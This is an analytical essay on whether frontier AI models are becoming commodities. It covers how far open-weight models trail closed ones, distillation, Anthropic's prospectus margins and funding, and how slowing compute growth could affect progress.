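Fogelson and colleagues use two software engineers to illustrate what each measure means to a buyer. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to succeed within that interval. Its success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep paying for a frontier model. Bernstein's analysts expect the same split between ordinary and demanding uses in the market, but here it follows from the arithmetic of the two measures, even if no one's progress slows.

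Even on tests with a ceiling, convergence can take years to start. Fogelson and colleagues applied METR's time-horizon trend to a leading developer and a fixed-budget developer that had equal compute when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success rates on four-minute tasks peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. The gap peaks at 34 points in late 2026 on one-hour tasks, and at 47 points around the start of 2028 on four-hour tasks. For most of 2026, then, the gap would be shrinking on four-minute tasks but still growing on the longer ones. They describe the results as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

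The framework leaves out contests in which only rank matters. If a customer gives the whole contract to the highest-scoring model, the leader wins it however small its lead becomes.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In practice, followers don't have fixed budgets. The best-documented ones are developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese companies, and their spending has grown along with everyone else's. Open-weight models also matter most for commoditisation, because anybody can sell access to them.

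Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with the earlier record of closed models. On average, open-weight models were four months behind and scored 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark data. Requiring a higher score outright lengthens the lag to six months. The 8-point gap also implies a lag of about six months, since the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year.

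The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between the scores of two closed models from 2025, GPT-5 (August) and Gemini 3 Pro (November). Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

The lag may be longer in practical work. Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts in spring 2026 that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and he estimated the true lag at about eight months, compared with the usual estimate of three to six. *How far behind are open models* reached a similar conclusion using tests with secret questions, which developers can't train for. It found that public benchmarks underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two, though both kinds of test showed the same trend. The private tests may also be biased, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions,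 and poor hosting may lower the scores.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The distinction between bounded and unbounded measures would predict a larger gap on the long task, but AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI warned that open-weight models had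 not yet matched the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Results from later in 2026 give no sign that cheaper models were about to catch up with the best. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 was better at developing software exploits than any previous open-weight model, but still far behind the leading American models. CAISI had already reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. In September, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In October, it found that they were six to seven months behind on an index of cyber capabilities.

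| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Second Thoughts | Newman's estimate for Chinese models in real use, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | almost 7 months for the best model |
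| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so their order in time doesn't show a trend. Only two comparisons used the same kind of test over time, and their results differ. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose by a month, while AISI's fell by a few months. The figures show that open-weight models have not caught up, but also have not fallen behind at the rate a fixed budget implies, which would have added almost a year to the lag between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models as a group, open or closed, have also stayed within 14 months of the American frontier since 2023, with an average lag of seven months and a minimum of four.

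The same lag in months gives the leader a larger lead in capability when the frontier moves faster. On the ECI, each month of lag put a follower about 0.7 points behind before April 2024 and about 1.25 points behind afterwards.

The strongest evidence for catching up comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory jumps ahead by finding a new way to improve models, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the record into three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, about half the time it took to catch up in the previous era.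 In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues call the halving remarkably consistent, but it covers only three eras, and the last drop is less than a third if the six-month figure is used. They also don't claim that the scores settle the matter. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the American models at writing exploits.

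Their figures also measure something different from Epoch AI's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since the frontier was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is the time until the follower reaches today's frontier. Epoch AI and AISI measure the backward-looking gap. It can look small just after the leader makes a large jump, because the old frontier was so recent, even if followers will need a long time to match the new one. The April jumps that AISI describes are an example.

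A lag of half a year hardly matters for some tasks, including some cyberattacks, because the lagging model can already do them well enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### How followers keep up

Followers stay this close with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, notes that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the followers' methods were no better than the leaders', and effective compute at the frontier grows about 14-fold a year, a tenfold disadvantage would put them about ten months behind. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a disadvantage of only about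 2.4- to 4.7-fold, so something other than the followers' own compute is making up the difference.

Ho doubts that having less compute will push companies to invent better methods. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and the richest laboratories can also pay the most for researchers. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

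Followers can copy methods instead, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with a fraction of the compute. But the leaders also copy from what their followers publish. A follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the cost of research.

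In distillation, a follower trains on the output of a leader's model. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

How much compute distillation saves depends on what the smaller model has to do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME but 83.9% on an easier mathematics test. A buyer who looked only at the easier test would think the smallest model had kept most of R1's ability. Ho guesses that, averaged over many kinds of task, distillation cuts compute several-fold, but not tenfold. That roughly matches the two- to fourfold saving the measured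 lag implies.

Distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, so a lab trying to catch up still has to build practice tasks and pay for the reinforcement learning itself. The Decoder suggests that reliance on distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on other tests.

If followers get this much help from the leaders' models, their progress depends on what the leaders do. Newman says that Chinese developers are "drafting off" the American frontier by training on the output of American models and concentrating on areas where those models have already succeeded. He expects that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, progress in China might slow too. The gap could still close, because followers would have time to finish copying, but they would be catching up with a frontier that had stopped moving and would then have no better models to learn from.

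Leading developers can also make it harder for others to catch up. They could keep their best models for themselves or for chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos in spring 2026, when it let outsiders use the model only for cybersecurity. Newman adds that the leading American labs now rarely publish their methods, while Chinese developers still describe many of theirs. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that some methods already spread slowly.

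Fogelson and colleagues say that secrecy would only delay convergence on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress in methods reaches everybody. But the delay could be long. If the fixed-budget developer's methods improved 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, while the leader kept its full rate, the gap in loss would peak at 0.37 after 4.3 years, compared with a peak of 0.20 when methods are shared. In year ten the gap would be 0.25, still above the shared-methods peak.

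Ho expects the gap between American and Chinese models to remain for the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips while American companies build much larger data centres. He also thinks leading companies may begin to gain more from using their own best models for research, which would widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. Another weakness of open-weight models is that they depend on developers choosing to release them. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open release, kept its next generation of models closed at first, and Alibaba seems to be moving the same way. Baidu moved towards open release after DeepSeek's success with R1.

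## Whether money moves from models to applications

Open-weight models have stayed several months behind the best closed ones. The commoditisation argument holds only if enough buyers regard the two as interchangeable despite that gap, and if margins then fall so far that developers cannot pay for a larger training run. Outsiders could only guess at those margins until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public.

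### Who has called models a commodity

In spring 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is an advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors. Sernau argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that Google was losing its edge to open projects such as Meta's leaked LLaMA model, not to OpenAI. He wrote that outsiders were getting good results for about $100, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable. He was warning his own employer and had nothing to sell. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo for SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but added that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

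The idea affected the stock market in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight reasoning model, at less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that good models would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied on social media that cheaper AI would send its use soaring, "turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of". If he is right, spending on chips should rise rather than fall as the commoditisation argument implies. Microsoft rents out computing power whichever model its customers choose, so it benefits when models are cheap and heavily used, although it also had a large stake in OpenAI.

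Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of the Indian company Infosys, argued in October 2024 that India should leave building large models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. Infosys makes its money by building and running software for other companies, so he was recommending the kind of work it already does.

By 2026 the view had supporters among investors, including Tunguz and the analysts at Bernstein. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested early in Anthropic, said that November that Altimeter had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure. He called Anthropic's share sale one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He was promoting a company he partly owned, but he was also counting a model developer as an application company, and the commoditisation argument treats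 the two as separate.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning is not a forecast.

### Whether buyers switch

Wheat of a given grade is a commodity. A miller buys from whichever farm is cheapest, no farm can charge much more than its costs for long, and none stays ahead of the others. Whether AI models are commodities depends on whether buyers switch freely between them, whether prices approach costs, and whether any developer keeps a lead.

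Switching models is technically easy for a business that calls one from its own software, and some platforms choose a model for each request automatically. TechCentral.ie reports that open models processed more than half the text on one such platform, Vercel, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. A shift that large in four months suggests that much of the work doesn't need a particular model.

Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Its models processed less than half the text, so customers paid at least 1.8 times as much per unit of text for Anthropic's models as for open models. The same buyers evidently treat some work as a commodity and pay extra for the rest, as Bernstein predicted. But Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who may switch more readily than a bank or a hospital.

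Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it. Customers who cared only about price would be unlikely to increase their spending that much. But OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an analysis for finance executives, points out that the figure is an average, which a few very large customers can dominate. The figure also doesn't show whether the same customers increased their spending on rival models even faster.

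Buyers may also switch because of quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to users disliking three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Customers who leave over quality are not treating models as interchangeable. The evidence that many left is weak, though, because OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, only slightly faster than Anthropic's.

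### Prices, costs and margins

The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. According to figures from the investment research firm Morningstar, cited by TechCentral.ie, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 in late 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, or about sevenfold a year.

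Prices have fallen very unevenly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell almost 32-fold a year for the higher levels of performance they studied but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The lower figure is close to estimates of how fast AI systems are becoming more energy-efficient. One would expect this if competition had already removed most of the margin on weak models, so that their prices could fall only as fast as the cost of running them. Although last year's capability gets cheaper quickly, a buyer who always wants the best model may save little, because top scores have often required more expensive models.

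A developer's margins can rise even as its prices fall. Suppose an answer costs $9 to produce and sells for $10, and two years later it costs 10 cents and sells for $1. The price has fallen by 90%, while the margin has risen from 10% to 90%. Anthropic's accounts follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), relying on a report by The Information, gives Anthropic's 2024 margin after server costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the later margins from the company's own figures.

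| Period | Revenue left after the cost of serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | The Decoder |
| First half of 2025 | 12% | Tom's Hardware |
| First half of 2026 | 85% | Tom's Hardware |

According to *Up the Stack*, competition should push the price of inference towards its marginal cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so its average price was nearly seven times its average serving cost. That is a margin of about 85%. In 2025 Anthropic had hoped to reach 77% by 2028, so it beat its plan by two years.

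Anthropic also cut prices in this period. It lowered the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, two months after OpenAI had cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, and higher usage added far more. Anthropic says it combined its September cuts with efficiency gains and preserved its margins. If so, its prices are falling along with its costs but remain well above them.

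The 85% needs several qualifications. A shortage can raise even a commodity's price far above its cost, as happens with wheat after a bad harvest. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, and it was using capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Part of its margin may therefore come from having booked chips early. In the third quarter it had to buy $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts at much higher prices, which was the main reason it returned to an operating loss.

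But a shortage of chips affects everyone who serves models on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechCentral.ie. Scarcity can't easily explain why customers pay twice as much for Opus when both models need the same kind of hardware. They could be paying for higher quality, security or familiarity, or Opus may be larger and cost more to run.

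The margin also leaves out the cost of creating the models. Most software companies also leave out development costs, but they can sell a finished program for years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned over 80% of its revenue from models it had released in the previous six months. OnlyCFO therefore recalculated the margin with half of research and development counted as a cost of sales, an admittedly arbitrary share, and got 55.5%. Counting all of it would give about 26%.

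### How long a lead lasts

On the last test, models look much more like commodities. Between March 2023 and September 2026, the company with the highest score among the Epoch capability index models listed earlier changed from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI, then to Google, and back to OpenAI. A list with more models would probably show more changes of leader.

Each model earns revenue for only a short time, which is consistent with this, although customers may also move to a new version simply because its developer replaces the old one with it. A leading developer is like a drug company whose patents expire after six months. It can charge far more than production costs while its product is new, but must keep releasing new products to have any income. So the second half of premise 3 is right about models that are six months old but mostly wrong about the newest ones.

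This weakens the next step of the argument, that developers of interchangeable models would have little reason to pay for another training run. A developer that earns most of its money from its latest models has a strong reason to pay for one, though it may not be able to afford it.

### What the developers earn

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the results up to June. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) adds the third quarter from an amended filing and notes that the interim statements are unaudited. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which summarises press reports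 of an investor presentation.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | −$3.0 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
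| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | Press reports; revenue calculated from growth |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | Press reports |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that is an accounting entry for notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. The operating result is a much better guide to the business.

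"Annualised revenue" deserves more suspicion because it usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is more than it has earned in any year. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. In October, Mills (2026) corrected this to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* attributes a similar figure to one unnamed person. An annualised figure of $50 billion implies about $4.2 billion for September alone, which is compatible with $10 billion for the quarter only if revenue rose steeply that month. Such a rise is possible, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

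Neither company looks like a commodity seller with shrinking revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to rise tenfold to make up for such a cut. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that lower prices had already increased usage of its lower-cost models and that it might cut prices again.

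### Whether sales can pay for the next model

The fourth premise depends on how much a model earns before rivals match it. Suppose the next training run costs $5 billion, and rivals match the resulting model after four months and compete away its margin. To recover the training cost, the model must earn $1.25 billion a month above its running costs during those four months. If the lead lasts twelve months, about $0.42 billion a month is enough. Halving the lead therefore doubles the required monthly income, just as doubling the training cost would.

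Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's results that the company kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.8 billion a month, after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. As a rough comparison, that would pay for the hypothetical $5 billion training run in under three months.

But the invented example understates the challenge if "the next run" means only the final training run, because a developer also has to pay for failed experiments, researchers and models it never sells. The margin calculated by OnlyCFO implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the half-year, or $1.6 billion a month. Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing budget. Sales thus covered the whole cost of developing new models and left about $0.2 billion a month, which administration and other expenses turned into a small loss.

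The next generation of models will also cost more than the last. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that spending on frontier training had grown 3.57-fold a year. If a developer's surplus remains a constant share of revenue, its revenue must grow just as fast, or 37% a quarter, to fund this spending. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% and OpenAI's grew 50%, both above this rate, but Anthropic's growth rate had fallen by two-thirds in three months. If growth stays below 37% for long, model sales alone will no longer support the historical pace of spending, even if no developer's margin collapses.

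Anthropic has bet heavily on further growth. By the time of its amended filing, it had promised about $895 billion for purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing. It can still cancel some of those contracts, but TechCentral.ie puts the firm commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, and that Anthropic could struggle if demand for its coding tools is nearing saturation.

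Anthropic's computing costs were already growing faster than its revenue in the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that these costs were $14.4 billion higher in the first nine months than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. This implies about $9.8 billion for the third quarter alone, more than in the first half. Each dollar spent on computing brought in about $1.73 of revenue, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. The expensive short-term contracts account for much of the fall, and Anthropic expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity.

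### Who else can pay

A developer whose sales don't cover its costs can keep training larger models if someone else expects to profit from them. OpenAI lost $3.6 billion a month in the third quarter and was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The second claim in premise 4, that developers have no source of money besides sales, was false in 2026.

Cloud companies and chipmakers have reasons to fund model developers that a bank wouldn't have. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's chips at a 30% profit margin. The cloud company gets $300 million back as profit, so it has effectively paid $700 million for shares worth $1 billion. It also keeps a large customer and may earn a commission by reselling the developer's models. A $5 billion training run could therefore be a good deal for the supplier even if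 the developer never earns the money back.

Many of Anthropic's investors are in this position. Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of its shares, rent it computing power and resell its models. Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that when Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion from share buyers and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make AI chips or rent them out.

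Other investors are paying for possible future earnings rather than present sales. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that view, the return on a training run includes a share of whatever later models might earn. Nobody can check such a forecast against today's margins, so companies can raise this money even when margins are poor, but it can also disappear quickly.

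Anthropic has spent little of what investors gave it. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which is consistent with its total operating losses of $12.3 billion from 2023 to mid-2026. Investors' money has served mainly as security for the long contracts, and Anthropic's cash is nearly twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year.

Several developers could lose such funding at once. The Paypers reported that investors who had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion a month later, after technology shares fell. The International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and suppliers never receive the revenue they counted on. Because the investors are also the suppliers, a loss in one area would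 weaken the companies best able to offset it in another.

The commitments also make it hard to move money out of models quickly. Anthropic must pay for most of its firm commitments regardless of how its business does. If its managers decided that applications were the better investment, the company would still have the chips and would still have to pay for them.

### Applications as a source of capability

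The commoditisation argument treats spending on applications as money lost to capability. But some of that spending makes the same model capable of more.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software around the model, which is the same for every developer. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. This improvement required no further training. The gain may be unusually large, because working out a game's rules requires remembering earlier moves, and many ordinary tasks depend less on memory. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models, but a customer who can use OpenAI's features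 may care more about the higher score.

Coding agents apply the same idea to paid work. A model on its own can only suggest a change to a program. An agent's harness lets it open the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The model can then recover from mistakes that would have ruined a single answer, so a harness can let the same model complete longer tasks.

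Moving money from training to harnesses may therefore slow progress very little, at least at first. Harnesses are also much cheaper to develop than models. But the gains from harnesses are limited. A harness can return an error message to the model, but the model has to be able to interpret it. Once the harness supplies all the relevant information, further gains must come from a better model or more computation.

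### Who captures the gain

Model developers have kept much of the gain from coding, the most successful application so far, though an independent company could in principle build the best harness and buy its models from the cheapest supplier. PYMNTS cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales partly because of its coding tool. Financial Express reports that, among customers who spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its applications rose from about 30% in late 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has introduced a version of ChatGPT for investment banking and equity research and has begun to sell advertising.

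A developer has a cost advantage over independent companies that buy its models. Suppose each user of a coding product consumes $100 worth of tokens a month at the developer's list price. An independent company pays that $100, while a developer with an 85% margin spends about $15 to produce the same tokens. The developer could sell a rival product for $60 a month and still make a profit, but an independent company that matched that price would lose $40 a month on every user.

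The advantage is smaller when chips are scarce. A developer that uses its last chips for its own product gives up the $100 another customer would have paid for those tokens, so its true cost is close to what the independent company pays. The independent company can also move simple work to open models, as Vercel's customers have done, and switch suppliers whenever another developer takes the lead. The threat from developers would grow if the shortage ended, unless competition also lowered the price of their best models.

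Distributors also take a share. Anthropic keeps 85% of its revenue after serving costs, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Part of that difference goes to cloud companies that resell its models, and they get it without making a model or an application.

Few independent application companies publish accounts, so their profits can't be properly compared with those of model developers. The available evidence supports the prediction in *Up the Stack* that developers would survive by moving into applications. It also undermines the last step of premise 4, because a company that both sells applications and trains models can spend its application profits on its next training run.

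### Capabilities that people don't yet use

Applications could attract far more money even if models never improved again. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between what AI systems can do, the products people build with them, and how widely organisations adopt those products. Each step takes time, because companies have to change jobs, rules and habits. They compare this to electricity, which did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production around electric motors, decades after the motors became available. As evidence that use lags behind capability, they cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

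Use has since spread quickly but remains shallow and uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population did, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. By November, ChatGPT alone had about 100 million paying customers, or just 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS. The other 1.1 billion or so used it without paying.

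Narayanan and Kapoor's account gives investors a good reason to fund applications, since a company that helps hospitals or insurers use existing models could grow for years without a better one. But it doesn't imply that investors will take that money from training, and in 2026 spending on both was rising. Anthropic's revenue suggests that capability still limits what customers will pay for. Customers spend most of their money on the newest models, even though models from the previous year cost a fraction of the price. They would have little reason to do so if slow-moving organisations were the only obstacle.

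## What slower compute growth would do to progress

The fifth premise of the commoditisation argument is that capability will grow more slowly once compute does. Developers in 2026 could still pay for larger training runs, but compute growth could slow even if funding and demand held up, because chips, power stations and factories take longer to build as orders get larger.

### Limits on building

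Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would not pay for a thousandfold expansion of compute at once. Because the returns are uncertain, they prefer to expand perhaps tenfold, sell the resulting products and then decide whether to continue. Each round also takes longer than the last, because larger orders depend on slower parts of the supply chain.

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
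|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch moved the date to around 2035 to allow for delays that accumulate with each round.

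Lead times can be shorter than the table suggests. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch concedes that each tenfold increase might add only four months to the lead time, but still expects a slowdown.

Training runs can also grow faster than the stock of chips for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs in 2024. Moving all of it into one run would allow a tenfold increase, about 17 months of growth at the historical rate of fivefold a year, but would leave no compute for experiments. Epoch likewise said reallocation could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years.

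In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) looks at cost instead. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. That would make the largest training system about 160 times as fast in four years, or 3.55 times as fast each year. Hardware performance per dollar improved about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. At this pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which seemed out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then.

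If spending stopped growing after 2028, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take another 22 years. A reader who started from chip production instead of budgets estimated a milder slowdown, to 1.56-fold a year. Nesov calculates that if Nvidia accepted lower profits, this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. He adds that text is running out. A model trained on the 2028 system might need 1,400 trillion tokens, which would mean using some 100 trillion tokens 14 times.

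Nesov's forecast depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success by about 2029. His later, very rough estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* still show a slowdown. They put the largest feasible models at 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so successive tenfold increases take one, two and four years. He thinks model size will probably never grow faster than it did in the year to September 2026.

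Developers' contracts do not yet show a slowdown. The $140 billion system Nesov described for 2028 would cost $28 billion a year if paid off over five years, before electricity and the supplier's profit. Anthropic's five largest computing deals, at an estimated $103 billion a year, could cover that, although Anthropic will need much of the capacity to serve its customers.

Signing a contract doesn't guarantee delivery, however. If AI takes 69% of the world's standard working memory in 2027, as forecast, its share can't double again. Once that share stops rising, growth has to come from new memory factories or from chips that need less memory. Local opposition is another obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

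### From compute to the length of tasks

How much would a slowdown in compute matter? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer this for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their argument begins with two equations. In the first, the horizon *H* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the gain from better methods *M*:

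H = F(M·C)

In the second, researchers improve methods by running experiments, which use compute *E*:

dM/dt = k·M^(1−β)·E^λ

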